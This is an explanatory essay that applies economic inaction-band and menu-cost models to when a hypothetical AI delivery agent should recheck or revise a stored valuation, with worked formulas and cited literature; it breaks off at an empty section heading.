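# Inaction Bands and Stale Valuations: When a Bounded Agent Looks Again, and How Wrong It Can Be Before It Does

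## What is an inaction band, and what has it to do with an AI agent?

In economics, an inaction band is the range of errors that a firm tolerates before it corrects them. Prices are the usual example. A shop sells a kettle for 40 dollars. Its supplier raises charges a little and a rival closes, so after a few weeks the most profitable price is 41, but the shop keeps its price at 40. Some weeks later the most profitable price reaches 44, and the shop raises its price straight to 44. Economists also apply this reasoning beyond pricing. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, give adjustment costs a major role in explaining investment, hiring, housing and trade in illiquid financial markets.

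In the kettle example, the *target* is the price the shop would charge if looking, thinking and relabelling were all free, and it moves over time. The *gap* is the current price minus the target, so a label of 40 against a target of 41 is a gap of −1. The *inaction band* is the range of gaps from −x̄ to x̄ in which the shop does nothing, and each edge of the band is a *trigger*. In the example, x̄ is 4. *Volatility*, written σ, is the standard deviation of the target's change over one unit of time, and it measures how fast the target wanders.

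*Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) models the loss from a wrong price as B times the gap squared per unit of time, where B stands for the *stakes*. The gap is squared because profit is nearly flat around its peak, so a small error costs almost nothing and a large one costs a lot. Each price change also costs a fixed sum ψ, the *revision cost*, whatever the size of the change. For prices, economists call this a menu cost, after the restaurant that has to reprint its menu.

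### Why the shop waits, then corrects in full

Suppose the kettle's label loses the shop 1 dollar a week when it is 1 dollar off, and a relabelling costs 30 dollars in staff time and catalogue changes. Correcting the 1-dollar error would take 30 weeks to pay for itself, and the target will have moved again long before that, perhaps back to where it was. At a gap of 4 dollars the loss is 16 a week, and the same 30 dollars pays for itself in under two weeks. Somewhere between those two gaps the balance tips. Danziger (1981), in *On the Optimal Policy of Price Adjustments*, located the tipping point for a firm whose costs and demand jump at random moments. At the trigger, the profit that the firm expects to lose before the next jump just equals the cost of changing the price. (His proof needs that cost to be small.)

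Once the shop has decided to pay for a new label, it should move the price all the way to 44. Moving it from 40 to 42 costs the same 30 dollars and leaves a gap of −2, which keeps losing 4 dollars a week. Constant small corrections would be even worse, because a target that never stops moving would require endless relabelling. Ahlin and Shintani (2006) point out in *Menu Costs and Markov Inflation* that a firm paying a fixed sum for each change can avoid infinite costs only by spacing its changes out.

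All of this depends on the cost being fixed. Suppose the cost grew with the square of the change, so that a 1-dollar move cost 1 dollar and a 4-dollar move cost 16. The shop could then make four moves of 1 dollar for a total of 4, or sixteen moves of 25 cents for a total of 1, so it would do best to follow the target in many small steps. Under the fixed cost, those sixteen moves cost 480 dollars, against 30 for a single jump. Dekel and colleagues list both kinds of cost among their examples, and they show that under mild conditions, with either kind, the actual choice doesn't fall when the best choice rises. The curvature of the cost determines how quickly the choice adjusts.

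When the target wanders with no trend, the best reset closes the gap in full. Danziger proves this for the firm in his model, and Alvarez and colleagues obtain the same result for theirs. But steady inflation gives the target a trend, so the firm sets its price past the current target. In the model of Alvarez and colleagues, the overshoot is roughly the inflation rate times half the expected wait until the next change. If the best price rises by 50 cents a month and the shop expects to relabel in eight months, it should set the new price about 2 dollars above the current best price.

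### From storerooms to prices

The rule is older than its use in pricing. Arrow, Harris and Marschak wrote down a method for restocking a storeroom in the summer of 1950, at a logistics conference of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the military. Their paper, *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), assumes that handling an order costs K, whatever its size, so a continuous flow of orders would be "infinitely expensive". If demand is known and steady at x units per period, the unit price is constant, and c measures the cost of holding stock, the best order is √(Kx/c). A fourfold rise in the handling cost therefore only doubles the order.

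For uncertain demand, Arrow and colleagues proposed a rule with two numbers. The storekeeper orders nothing while the stock is above the lower number, s. Once it falls to s or below, the storekeeper orders enough to bring it back up to the higher number, S. Rules of this type have been called "Ss rules" ever since. Arrow and colleagues chose the form of the rule and then looked for the best s and S, but they did not prove that no other kind of rule could do better. Herbert Scarf proved this at the end of the decade. His proof, in *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem*, applies when the ordering cost has a fixed part and a part proportional to the order, and all other costs are convex, meaning that each further step away from the best stock costs at least as much as the one before.

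In the 1951 paper, the three scholars suggested in passing that the idea could apply to reserves of manpower and stand-by devices as well as goods on shelves. They also recognized that s and S depend on an estimate of demand from past records, so the rule for when to act can itself go out of date. They left for later work the case where the storekeeper revises both numbers as new observations come in.

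Economists applied the rule to prices in the 1970s. In 1972, Robert Barro modeled a firm that has a fixed cost of changing its price and faces demand that follows a random walk, in which each step up or down is a matter of chance. The firm changes its price when the accumulated change in demand reaches a ceiling or a floor, so the band has two edges instead of the storeroom's one. In 1977, Sheshinski and Weiss removed the uncertainty and let the general price level rise at a constant rate. Their firm keeps its price fixed for equal periods while inflation lowers its real value, the price relative to other prices, from S to s, and then raises the price to bring the real value back to S.

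Actual prices do stay fixed for long stretches. Sheshinski, Tishler and Weiss (1981), in *Inflation, Costs of Adjustment, and the Amplitude of Real Price Changes*, gathered monthly prices for instant coffee and noodles, each made in Israel by a local monopoly. The noodle price did not change for 51 months, from April 1967 to July 1971, while its real value fell from 1.08 to 0.89 on their index. The price then rose by only 3.8 per cent, far too little to restore its earlier real value. Price controls may partly explain this pattern. The firms had to apply to a state agency for price increases, and the three economists saw signs that the controls had delayed increases after the war of June 1967.

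### A stored estimate in place of a price

A price is a number that someone set in the past and keeps using as conditions change. An estimate of how useful something is can be the same.

An AI agent is software that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Suppose one runs a company's deliveries, and the company leases a reserve warehouse for days when the main depot is full. The agent once estimated that the warehouse contributes 100 a week to delivering on time, stored that figure, and has reused it ever since. The figure is a *cached valuation*, a stored estimate of how much a means contributes to an end, which the agent uses without working it out again. Storing it is sensible because the original calculation needed forecasts of demand, road times and breakdowns, and repeating it for every parcel would cost more in computing than the warehouse could ever save.

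Meanwhile the true worth drifts. If a new ring road speeds up the main depot, the reserve might now be worth 85 a week, a gap of +15. If instead a large customer signs up, it might be worth 120, a gap of −20. In the kettle's terms, the true worth is the target, σ measures how changeable the delivery business is, and B measures how much the company loses when the agent acts on a wrong figure.

The squared loss is a fair approximation in this example if the agent uses the figure of 100 each week to decide how much stock to hold in reserve. A slightly wrong figure then leads to slightly too much or too little stock, so the loss is small near the right answer and grows faster and faster away from it. The squared loss would not fit if the agent used the figure only to decide whether to keep the lease, because an error would do no harm until it was large enough to change the decision, and then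 it would do a lot. The analogy between prices and stored valuations is an inference from the economic models, and none of the results above comes from an experiment on an AI system.

### Noticing, working out, changing course

People who complain that someone "never updated" usually conflate three failures, each with its own cost. An agent may fail to notice that its figure is wrong, notice but not work out the new one, or have the new one and carry on as before. In the warehouse case, noticing might mean pulling last month's delivery records and finding that the reserve was hardly used. Working out the new figure means rerunning the forecasts to get 85. Changing course means acting on the 85 by moving stock, renegotiating the lease, and perhaps paying a penalty to leave.

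These can happen separately in practice. An agent can learn from a run of half-empty weeks that 100 is too high without learning by how much. An agent that knows the worth is 85 may be right to stay another year if leaving costs more than the difference.

Economists have three main families of model for this kind of delay, and each attaches a cost to a different step. In menu-cost models, the cost falls on the reset. For the shop, the reset is a new label. For the delivery agent, whose stale item is a number in memory, the natural counterpart is recalculating that number. In costly-observation models, the firm pays a fixed *observation cost*, φ, to find out what the gap is. One look reveals the gap exactly, so the firm can then work out the new price at no extra cost. In the third family, changing course is costly because the firm can't recover part of what it spent to enter. This can keep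 a firm in a market (or a warehouse) well after its reason for entering has disappeared.

The menu-cost family is the best known of the three, and its firm is well informed even when it leaves its price alone. Danziger assumes that the firm has "full knowledge of the profit" that other prices would bring, and the firm that Ahlin and Shintani describe observes the general price level instantly. Alvarez and colleagues distinguish how often a firm reviews its price from how often it changes it. With a menu cost alone, reviewing is free and the firm does it continuously. With an observation cost alone, the firm reviews at intervals and changes its price every time, since it has no reason to leave a gap open once it has seen it. Only a firm that faces both costs will sometimes review its price, find a modest error and leave it.

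The firm has examined a price inside the band and declined to change it, whereas a cached valuation may not have been examined at all. Suppose two delivery agents both have 100 in memory for a warehouse that is worth 85. One monitors the true worth continuously and judges a gap of 15 too small to act on. The other last checked in spring. If the worth drifts without sudden jumps, the first agent's error can never pass the trigger, because the agent acts when it gets there. The second agent's error has no such ceiling, and its likely size depends on how long ago the agent looked and how fast the warehouse's worth has been changing since.

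The first agent is slightly odd. A shop that knows its price is 4 dollars off may still have to pay for a new label, but an agent that knows its figure is too high by 15 already has the new figure, and overwriting one number in memory takes almost no compute. The revision cost makes sense here only if the agent's free view of the gap is rougher than a full recalculation, or if other things depend on the stored number, such as routes and stock plans that the agent would have to redo. Both are plausible for a delivery business. Still, the agent that sees its own error for free is best treated as a benchmark for the more forgetful agent.

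Anyone who relies on either agent's figure needs to know when the agent will look again and how wrong the figure can be by then.

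## How wide is the band when the agent can see its error for free?

The best trigger for the agent that monitors the warehouse continuously depends on how fast the true value moves and how much a wrong figure and a revision each cost. The menu-cost model combines these three quantities in one formula.

In the model, the target follows a random walk, so each week's change is as likely to be up as down and doesn't depend on earlier changes. Ups and downs partly cancel, so a target that typically moves by 5 in one week moves by about 10 in four weeks, not 20. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, grows by σ² every week, so economists quote σ per square root of a week.

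Suppose σ is 5 for the warehouse, B is 0.02 and ψ is 3, numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A gap of 10 then loses the company 2 a week, and a gap of 20 loses it 8. The revision cost of 3 covers rerunning the forecasts and redoing the stock plans that depend on the figure. Since the worth has no trend, the best reset closes the gap in full, so the agent only has to choose x̄.

### Balancing the two costs

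A narrow band keeps the figure accurate but requires many revisions, and a wide band does the reverse. To find the best width, the agent needs the average weekly costs of error and of revision as functions of x̄.

The weekly cost of revisions depends on how long the gap takes to reach the trigger. Suppose the gap moves by one unit at each step, up or down with equal chance. From a gap of x, its square becomes either (x+1)² or (x−1)², which average x² + 1, so the squared gap grows by 1 per step on average, whatever the gap's size. For a target with volatility σ, it grows by σ² per week on average. The squared gap starts at zero after a reset and reaches x̄² at the trigger, so the average wait between resets is x̄²/σ² weeks. Alvarez and colleagues get the same answer by solving a differential equation. Each reset costs ψ, so revisions cost ψσ²/x̄² a week on average.

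The same method, applied to the fourth power, gives the average loss from being wrong. The average of (x+1)⁴ and (x−1)⁴ is x⁴ + 6x² + 1, and the 1 becomes negligible when the steps are small. So the fourth power of the gap grows by 6σ²x² per week on average. Between one reset and the next it grows from zero to x̄⁴, so the squared gaps over the whole wait add up to x̄⁴/(6σ²) on average. Dividing by the average wait gives an average squared gap of x̄²/6, which makes the average loss Bx̄²/6 a week. If the gap spent equal time in every part of the band, the average squared gap would be x̄²/3. It is half that because each reset returns the gap to the middle, and it spends most of its time near there.

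The agent's average weekly cost is therefore

Bx̄²/6 + ψσ²/x̄²

Multiplying the two terms together cancels x̄ and leaves Bψσ²/6, so their product is the same for every band. When two positive numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting Bx̄²/6 equal to ψσ²/x̄² gives

x̄ = (6σ²ψ/B)^(1/4)

Dixit (1991) first obtained essentially this fourth-root formula in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*. Alvarez and colleagues derived it in a different way for a firm that discounts future profits. For such a firm the formula is an approximation, which they report is very accurate over a large range of revision costs. It is exact if the agent cares equally about all future weeks, as in the derivation above.

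For the warehouse, 6 × 25 × 3 / 0.02 is 22,500, and its fourth root is 12.25. An agent with 100 in memory therefore leaves the figure alone until the true worth reaches 87.75 or 112.25, which takes 6 weeks on average. The company loses 3 a week when the gap is at the trigger but only 0.5 a week on average, and revisions cost another 0.5 a week. (The weekly loss at the trigger equals ψ only by coincidence.) The agent would leave the figure at 100 when the worth had fallen to 85 only if a revision cost more than 6.75, instead of 3.

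Alvarez and colleagues use more realistic numbers for a firm. Its costs move with a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year, its markup is about 15 per cent, and changing a price costs 6 per cent of a year's profit. With those values, the firm waits until its price is about 16 per cent too high or too low, and changes it one and a half times a year.

The waits vary widely around their average. The adjustment hazard, which is the probability of acting in the next moment, is close to zero just after a reset because the gap has hardly had time to move. It then rises and levels off, at about 0.21 a week in the warehouse example. A figure that has stood for 30 weeks is no more likely to change next week than one that has stood for 15, and its error is probably no larger. The age of a stored figure is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy when the agent sees its gap for free. This no longer holds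 once the agent has to pay to look.

### Why the trigger is not closer in

At a gap of about 7, the stale figure already loses the agent 1 a week, which equals its average weekly loss from errors and revisions combined. If gaps could only grow, the agent should reset then. But because the worth follows a random walk, the error may disappear without a revision. From a gap of 7, the worth has a 43 per cent chance of returning to the stored figure before the gap reaches 12.25. The agent accepts a slightly higher weekly loss to keep that chance.

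Economists usually find the trigger from the future cost the agent expects at each gap. In the warehouse example, an agent with a gap of 6 expects to pay 1.27 more over the long run than an agent that has just reset. The extra cost is 2.67 for a gap of 10 and 2.995 for a gap of 12. Resetting at a gap of 10 would mean paying 3 to save 2.67. At 12.25 the extra cost is exactly 3, so the agent is indifferent between carrying on and resetting, a condition called *value matching*.

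Value matching alone does not determine the trigger, because an agent that always reset at a gap of 10 would satisfy it too. Its extra cost would also be 3 at the trigger, but would still be rising steeply there, by 0.33 for each unit of gap. Suppose this agent waited one more hour at a gap of 10. The gap would move by about 0.3. If it moved outward, the agent would reset and incur the cost of 3 it was about to incur anyway. If it moved inward, the agent would save about 0.1. Waiting therefore saves about 0.05 on average, while an hour at a gap of 10 costs only 0.012, so a trigger of 10 is too low.

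A trigger at 15 has the opposite problem, because the agent waits too long. At a gap of 12.75, its expected cost is 3.52 higher than it would be right after a reset, yet it could reset immediately for 3. A trigger at 12.25 is the only one where the extra cost levels off just as it reaches 3, so the agent gains nothing by waiting another hour or by acting sooner. This second condition, that the extra cost levels off at the trigger, is called *smooth pasting*.

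With the trigger at 10 or 15, though, the agent's weekly cost is only 1.08 instead of 1. The cost curve is so flat around its minimum that an agent could set a reasonable band even if it had to estimate ψ, B and σ from scanty records. If it believes a revision costs twice what it does, its band will be 19 per cent too wide and its weekly cost 6 per cent too high. If it overestimates volatility by a factor of two, its weekly cost will be 25 per cent too high.

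### Cheap revisions, restless targets and low stakes

The fourth root makes it hard to guess how the band's width responds to each input. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time in the warehouse example.

| | Trigger | Average wait between resets | Average weekly cost, errors plus revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: σ = 5, B = 0.02, ψ = 3 | ±12.25 | 6 weeks | 1 |
| Revision cost 10,000 times smaller: ψ = 0.0003 | ±1.22 | 10 hours | 0.01 |
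| Volatility four times larger: σ = 20 | ±24.5 | 1.5 weeks | 4 |
| Stakes 100 times smaller: B = 0.0002 | ±38.7 | 60 weeks | 0.1 |

When the revision cost falls ten-thousandfold, the band narrows only tenfold. Halving the band quadruples the number of resets and cuts the average loss to a quarter, so it is worth doing only if each reset costs a sixteenth as much. Even a tiny revision cost justifies a noticeable error. At a cost of 0.0003, one ten-thousandth of the original, the agent still lets its figure drift by 1.2 per cent of the warehouse's worth before revising it.

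A simpler rule would be to revise whenever one week's loss exceeds the revision cost. In the starting case, this gives the same trigger as the formula, by the coincidence already mentioned. At a revision cost of 0.0003, however, it puts the trigger at 0.12, a tenth of the formula's value, because it ignores that the gap may close by itself and that the agent will soon have to revise again. Akerlof and Yellen, and also Mankiw, made roughly this one-off comparison in the 1980s when they studied how small costs keep prices from changing. Dixit calculated that the lasting effects of temporary shocks are two orders of magnitude larger in his menu-cost model than under their assumptions.

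Cheaper computing should therefore shrink the errors AI agents tolerate, but slowly. If the cost of rerunning the warehouse forecasts fell by half every year, the best band would take four years to halve. That assumes the cost of revision is mostly computing. If most of it is redoing the stock plans, cheaper computing would hardly change the band.

When volatility rises, the agent revises more often and is also more wrong. If σ goes from 5 to 20, the best band doubles, because a narrow band around such a volatile target would make the agent revise constantly. The target still crosses the wider band faster, so resets come four times as often. The average loss from errors rises from 0.5 to 2 a week. Someone who saw the agent revise its figure every ten days might well take this for diligence and trust the figure more, even though the typical error had doubled.

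If the agent kept its old trigger of 12.25 after the business became more volatile, it would reset about every two and a half days and pay 8.5 a week instead of 4. The band is itself a stored quantity that can go stale, so an agent that has never reconsidered its estimate of σ may make many more revisions when volatility rises.

The band grows without limit as the stakes fall. With B at one ten-thousandth of its starting value, the trigger is ±122, more than the warehouse's entire original value. The agent could keep believing that a worthless building contributes 100 a week, and it would be right not to check, because the belief loses it almost no money. The average loss falls with the square root of B, so it stays small even as the error grows. The error can become expensive if the stakes rise while the agent still remembers the old figure. A later section covers how much error can build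 up this way.

Diaby and Morozumi (2019), in *Sectoral Heterogeneities in Price Rigidity and Returns to Scale*, apply this reasoning to differences between industries by mapping a firm's pricing problem onto Dixit's model. Returns to scale measure how much output grows when a firm increases its inputs by a given proportion. A firm with low returns that sets its price too low must serve the extra customers at ever higher unit cost, so the mistake is expensive. Higher returns reduce that loss and flatten the profit curve around its peak, which corresponds to a lower B. The firm's band therefore widens, and it changes its price less often.

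To see how large the effect might be, Diaby and Morozumi estimated returns to scale for 447 American manufacturing industries over 1987–2011 and used the estimates in a calibrated model. In the model, raising returns from 0.87 to the average of 1.12 raised the share of prices that stayed unchanged in a given month from 73 to 80 per cent. They also found that, across 200 of those industries, prices tended to be stickier where returns were higher, after allowing for labour costs, industry concentration and inflation.

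### A target with a direction

So far the warehouse's worth has wandered with no trend. Now suppose it falls by exactly 1 every week as customers move to the other side of the city. The agent knows this, so it allows for the trend when it resets, as the shop did under steady inflation. It sets the figure below the current worth and resets again when the figure is too high by the same amount.

Alvarez and colleagues show that in this case, with a weekly drift of μ, the gap should travel a total distance of (6μψ/B)^(1/3) between resets, half of it on each side of zero. For the warehouse, with B and ψ as before, that distance is about 9.7. The agent sets its figure 4.8 below the current worth and revises it about ten weeks later, when the figure is 4.8 above. At that point the company is losing 0.47 a week, which equals the agent's average weekly cost of errors and revisions. Once the gap passes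 zero, a pure drift only widens it, so the agent has no reason to wait longer. By contrast, the agent facing a random walk waited until its loss was three times its average cost.

The band is also lopsided. Suppose the agent inherits a figure and finds that it is 9 too low. It should leave the figure alone, because the falling worth will close the gap without a correction. A figure that is 5 too high needs correcting at once. In general, the agent tolerates an error about twice as large if the drift will shrink it than if the drift will increase it.

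Because the formula now has a cube root, cutting the revision cost by a factor of 10,000 narrows the band about 22-fold, compared with tenfold for a random walk. A lower revision cost reduces predictable error more than random error because each reset keeps the valuation accurate for a known length of time.

Most real targets both drift and wander. Over a short wait the wandering matters more, because the typical distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of time, while the distance a trend covers grows in proportion to time. With σ at 5 and a drift of 1 a week, the drift matches the wandering only after 25 weeks. Resets come about every 6 weeks, so the symmetric band of ±12.25 is still a decent guide. Alvarez and colleagues computed the best rule for a firm that also pays to observe its gap, at inflation rates of 5, 20 and 60 per cent a year. The band is almost symmetric at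 5 per cent and plainly lopsided at 60 per cent.

An agent can sometimes remove a known drift altogether. Instead of storing 100, it could store "100, less 1 for each week since the start of March", so that only the unpredictable part of the movement can open a gap. Alvarez and colleagues make the equivalent point that, for a firm that pays only to observe, setting a path for its price instead of a single price has the same effect as removing inflation. A shop may need a new label every week to follow such a path, but software only has to do a subtraction, so an agent that stores a bare figure for something with an obvious trend is making an avoidable mistake.

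### When the rule changes shape

The simple band assumes that a revision costs the same whether the correction is large or small. Suppose instead that revising the warehouse figure costs 3 plus 0.1 for each unit of change, because a larger change means moving more stock. Closing the last unit of the gap would save the agent about 0.04 in future losses and cost 0.1, so it should stop with roughly 1 unit uncorrected. The agent now needs two reset points, one for figures that were too high and one for figures that were too low. Dai and Yao (2011) prove that a rule with two triggers and two reset points is optimal for a stock that moves as a random walk in continuous time, and they give a method for computing all four numbers.

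A deeper exception arises in markets where a seller has no single best price. In *(Q,S,s) Pricing Rules*, Burdett and Menzio (2013) describe buyers who search for a seller. Some find only one and must take its price or go without, while others find two and buy from the cheaper. If all sellers charged the same price, any one of them could gain by undercutting slightly and winning every buyer who had found two. But if competition pushed every price down to cost, a seller would do better to charge Q, the most that buyers will pay, and sell only to those who had found no other seller. Identical sellers therefore end up charging different prices, and each earns the same profit at any price within a range.

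If we add inflation and a small menu cost, the seller keeps its price fixed until inflation has reduced the real price to a floor, s. It then pays the menu cost and picks a new real price at random from the range between S and Q. While the real price is falling from Q to S, the seller would not change it even if changing were free, since every price in that range is equally profitable. The menu cost keeps it from changing the price only between S and s. When the menu cost is large, the range between S and Q shrinks to a point and the ordinary Ss rule returns. For menu costs in between, the market can settle into either pattern.

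Burdett and Menzio observe that in the earlier menu-cost models they survey, where the Ss rule is optimal, identical sellers would all set the same price if there were no menu costs. The gap, and therefore the band, makes sense only if there is one target to measure from. An economist who saw prices stay still for months and assumed an Ss rule would attribute all of that stillness to menu costs and overestimate them. Their follow-up, *The (Q,S,s) pricing rule* (2017), added shocks to individual sellers, so that prices could fall as well as rise, and fitted the model to data on actual prices. Customers' difficulty in finding sellers accounted for most of the stickiness, although menu costs mattered more than in their earlier estimates.

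A delivery agent valuing a warehouse is not competing for searching customers, and the warehouse has one true worth, but an observer could still make the same mistake about the agent. If the agent uses its figure only to decide whether to keep a lease that costs 60 a week, storing 100 when the true worth is 85 does no harm, because both are above 60. An observer who saw the agent keep the 100 for a year might conclude that revising it was expensive, when the agent had no reason to revise it.

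## What if the agent must pay to find out how wrong it is?

The delivery agent that last checked its figure in spring can't use a trigger, because it doesn't know its gap. To learn what the warehouse is worth now, it has to pull the delivery records and rerun the forecasts. Suppose this costs φ = 3, the same as a revision cost the agent that could see its gap for free, and reveals the true worth exactly. Overwriting the stored number then costs nothing, so the agent only has to decide how long to wait before it looks again.

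Ricardo Caballero analysed a problem of this kind in 1989, and Ricardo Reis developed it in 2006 into a model of firms that learn nothing new between costly updates. Alvarez and colleagues solve a simple version with the same squared loss and random walk as the menu-cost model.

### Looking at set intervals

Right after a look the gap is zero. From then on the squared gap grows by σ² a week on average, so t weeks later it averages σ²t. Over a wait of τ weeks it climbs steadily from zero to σ²τ, and its average over the whole wait is half of that. The agent's average weekly cost, counting errors and looks, is

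Bσ²τ/2 + φ/τ

As with the band, the sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

τ = √(2φ/(Bσ²))

For the warehouse this is the square root of 12, so the agent looks about every 3.5 weeks. Errors cost the company 0.87 a week and looking costs another 0.87, for a total of 1.73. The agent that saw its gap for free paid 1 a week, even though each of its revisions also cost 3.

The agent waits the same length of time after every look, whatever it finds. Each look closes the gap, and a random walk's next move doesn't depend on its earlier ones, so the agent always restarts from the same position. Economists call this a *time-dependent rule*, because the agent acts at set times regardless of the gap. The menu-cost firm follows a *state-dependent rule*, since it acts when its gap is large enough.

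A small cost of looking justifies a long wait between looks, for the same reason that a small menu cost justified a wide band. Cutting the cost of a look ten-thousandfold, from 3 to 0.0003, would shorten the wait only a hundredfold, to just under six hours.

At each look, the gap is the sum of many small independent changes, so it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ√τ, or 9.3. The gap therefore has no maximum. It exceeds 12.25, the trigger of the agent with free sight, at about 19 per cent of looks, and it exceeds 20 at about 3 per cent.

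When the agent looks on a fixed schedule, the likely error in its figure depends only on the figure's age. The error has a standard deviation of 5 one week after a look and 8.7 after three weeks. An outsider who knows when the agent last looked and how volatile the business is can therefore work out how far to trust the figure. This was not so when looking was free, because a figure that had stood for 30 weeks was probably no worse than one that had stood for 15.

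### Why a trigger beats a clock

The agent on a clock acts every 3.5 weeks and the agent with free sight acts every 6 weeks on average, so comparing their errors directly isn't very informative. If both reset every 6 weeks on average, how much more accurate is the agent with free sight, which chooses when to reset?

As with the band, we can use the fourth power of the gap. Its average growth doesn't depend on how the agent chooses when to reset, so under any rule the expected total of the squared gaps between two resets is the expected fourth power of the gap at reset, divided by 6σ². Accuracy therefore depends only on the size of the gaps at which the agent resets.

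Under both rules, the squared gap at a reset averages 25 × 6 = 150. The agent with a trigger always resets when the squared gap is exactly 150, so the fourth power of its gap is always 22,500. The agent on a clock sometimes finds a squared gap of 4 and sometimes one of 600. Its gap is normally distributed, so the average fourth power is three times the square of the variance, or 67,500. Dividing each fourth power by 6σ², and then by the average wait of six weeks, gives an average squared gap over time of 25 for the trigger and 75 for the clock, so the trigger has one third of the mean squared error.

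No rule does better than the trigger at that frequency. Under any rule with an average wait of six weeks, the squared gaps at reset average 150, and the average fourth power of the gap is smallest when those squared gaps are all equal, as they are under the trigger. The clock resets the figure in some weeks when it is nearly right and leaves large errors in place until the scheduled date.

The same factor of three appears in control engineering. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) considers a system that random disturbances push away from its set point. One controller returns it to the set point at fixed times, and another does so whenever it has strayed by a given distance. The factor of three holds when both act equally often on average. Under the second controller, the error has a triangular distribution that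 peaks at zero and falls linearly to zero at the trigger distance.

Åström and Bernhardsson get a larger factor when they compare the trigger with a standard digital controller, which would have to measure 4.7 times as often to match the trigger's accuracy. That controller measures at fixed times and applies a constant push until the next measurement, so it corrects the error gradually instead of in one jump. They also find that the trigger's advantage grows when the controller acts rarely and the system is unstable, meaning that deviations grow on their own.

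Later work suggests that the advantage extends beyond the simplest case. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) reports that, at equal average frequency, acting on events also outperforms acting on a clock for a class of second-order systems, whose state takes two numbers to describe. A real controller also needs some minimum time between actions. *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* adds that restriction and finds that acting on events can still be better.

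These comparisons count corrections and treat monitoring as free. That is reasonable for a sensor on a motor, but an agent that pays 3 to see its gap can't watch for a trigger. Åström and Bernhardsson consider a compromise in which the controller checks at a fast fixed rate and acts only if the error is past the trigger. It works almost as well as constant monitoring when checks are much more frequent than corrections. To do the same, the warehouse would need a daily reading that costs almost nothing and follows the true worth closely.

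### When the business is more volatile than the agent thinks

Both agents chose their rules believing that σ is 5. Suppose it is really 20, perhaps because a competitor has started poaching customers every week, and neither agent knows.

The agent that sees its gap for free keeps it within 12.25 by resetting every two and a half days. The agent that looks on a fixed schedule still does so every 3.5 weeks, and by then the gap has a standard deviation of 37. About 74 per cent of the times it looks, it finds a gap larger than 12.25. About 18 per cent of the time the gap is larger than 50, which is half the value the agent had stored for the warehouse.

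| Believed σ = 5, true σ = 20 | Agent with a trigger | Agent on a clock |
|---|---|---|
| Time between resets | 2.6 days on average | 3.5 weeks |
| Gap at a reset | always 12.25 | standard deviation 37 |
| Weekly cost of errors | 0.5 | 13.9 |
| Weekly cost of revisions or looks | 8 | 0.9 |
| Total, against the best rule for σ = 20 | 8.5 against 4 | 14.7 against 6.9 |

Both agents pay the same multiple of the least they could have paid, a little more than double. The agent with a trigger spends the extra money on revisions, which show up in a log and a computing bill. With the agent on a clock, the company loses 13.9 a week on bad stock decisions, but an audit of the revision log alone would not reveal this because the revisions look perfectly regular.

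The agent that looks on a fixed schedule can still find out how wrong it is if it records what each look reveals. It expects gaps with a standard deviation of 9.3, so about one look in twenty should find a gap of more than 18.6. If σ is actually 20, more than six looks in ten will find one that large. Two or three such gaps should be enough for the agent to raise its estimate of σ, and the square-root formula would then have it look every six days. However, it gets no warning before its first look, and it loses the evidence if it overwrites 100 with 60 and keeps no record of the old figure.

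Overestimating σ is less dangerous for accuracy. The agent then looks too often, and its errors are smaller than they need be.

### Paying to look, then paying again to change

So far the agent has paid either to look or to change its figure, but in a delivery business it might well pay for both. A look costs φ for the records and forecasts. If the agent then changes the figure, it must redo the stock plans that depend on it, which costs ψ. Alvarez and colleagues' model of firms combines the two costs, and firms do report in surveys that they review prices more often than they change them.

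Each look leads to a choice between two actions. If the gap is outside a band, the agent pays ψ, resets the gap to zero, and looks again after a wait of τ̂. If the gap x is inside the band, it keeps the figure and looks again after a shorter wait:

τ̂ − (x/σ)²

The subtracted term, (x/σ)², is the number of weeks the expected squared gap takes to grow from zero to x². An agent that finds a gap of x therefore has the same expected squared error as one that reset (x/σ)² weeks ago and hasn't looked since, so it waits only for the remainder of τ̂. Whatever gap it found last time, the agent looks again when its expected squared gap reaches σ²τ̂.

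Suppose looking costs 3 and changing the figure costs another 3. The approximations of Alvarez and colleagues then give a band of about ±6 and a wait τ̂ of 4.3 weeks before the next look if the agent resets its figure. If it finds the worth at 95 but keeps its figure of 100, the gap of 5 shortens the wait by a week, to 3.3 weeks. Its stock plans still use 100, though the agent remembers the 95.

When looking was the only cost, the agent waited 3.5 weeks. It now waits longer because more than half of the looks that follow a reset lead to a change of figure, which raises the average cost of a look from 3 to about 4.7. Putting 4.7 in place of 3 in the square-root formula gives the 4.3 weeks.

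The band is narrower because the agent can't watch its gap between looks. An agent that could see its gap for free could let it reach 12.25, because it would know as soon as that happened. An agent that must pay to look, and finds a gap of 10, would not know. If it keeps the figure, it must either pay for another look soon or let a large error drift unobserved, so it does better to pay ψ at once. The band narrows further as looking becomes more expensive.

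Smooth pasting fails here for a related reason. When looking was free, the extra cost levelled off at the trigger because the agent could always wait one more hour and decide again. When each look costs money, an agent that doesn't reset now goes weeks without information. The extra cost is still rising when it reaches ψ, so the curve has a kink at the trigger.

The formulas are approximations, reliable only when a look costs at least about a fifth as much as a change of figure. When looks are much cheaper, the agent checks almost continuously, and the band widens towards the 12.25 of the menu-cost model. Alvarez and colleagues confirmed the rules numerically for a firm whose looks cost twice as much as its price changes, and the formula for the next look came very close to the numerical result.

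The number of looks per change depends almost entirely on the ratio of the cost of looking to the cost of changing. When both costs are 3, the agent looks a little less than twice for every change. If volatility rises, or if both costs fall in the same proportion, the agent looks and changes more often, but the number of looks per change hardly moves. An observer who could count looks and changes could therefore infer which cost is larger without knowing σ or B.

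The adjustment hazard also changes shape. It is zero for the first 4.3 weeks after a reset, because the agent isn't looking, and then more than half of all figures change at once. The figures that don't change have different gaps and so different waits, which spreads their next looks over about a week and a half. From then on the hazard rises and falls in waves, each near a multiple of 4.3 weeks. Of two figures that have both stood for eight weeks, the agent may have checked one in the past few days and the other more than three and a half weeks ago, so an outsider can no longer judge how stale a figure is from the date of its last change. The agent should record the date of the last look and the gap it found.

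### A vague sense of the gap

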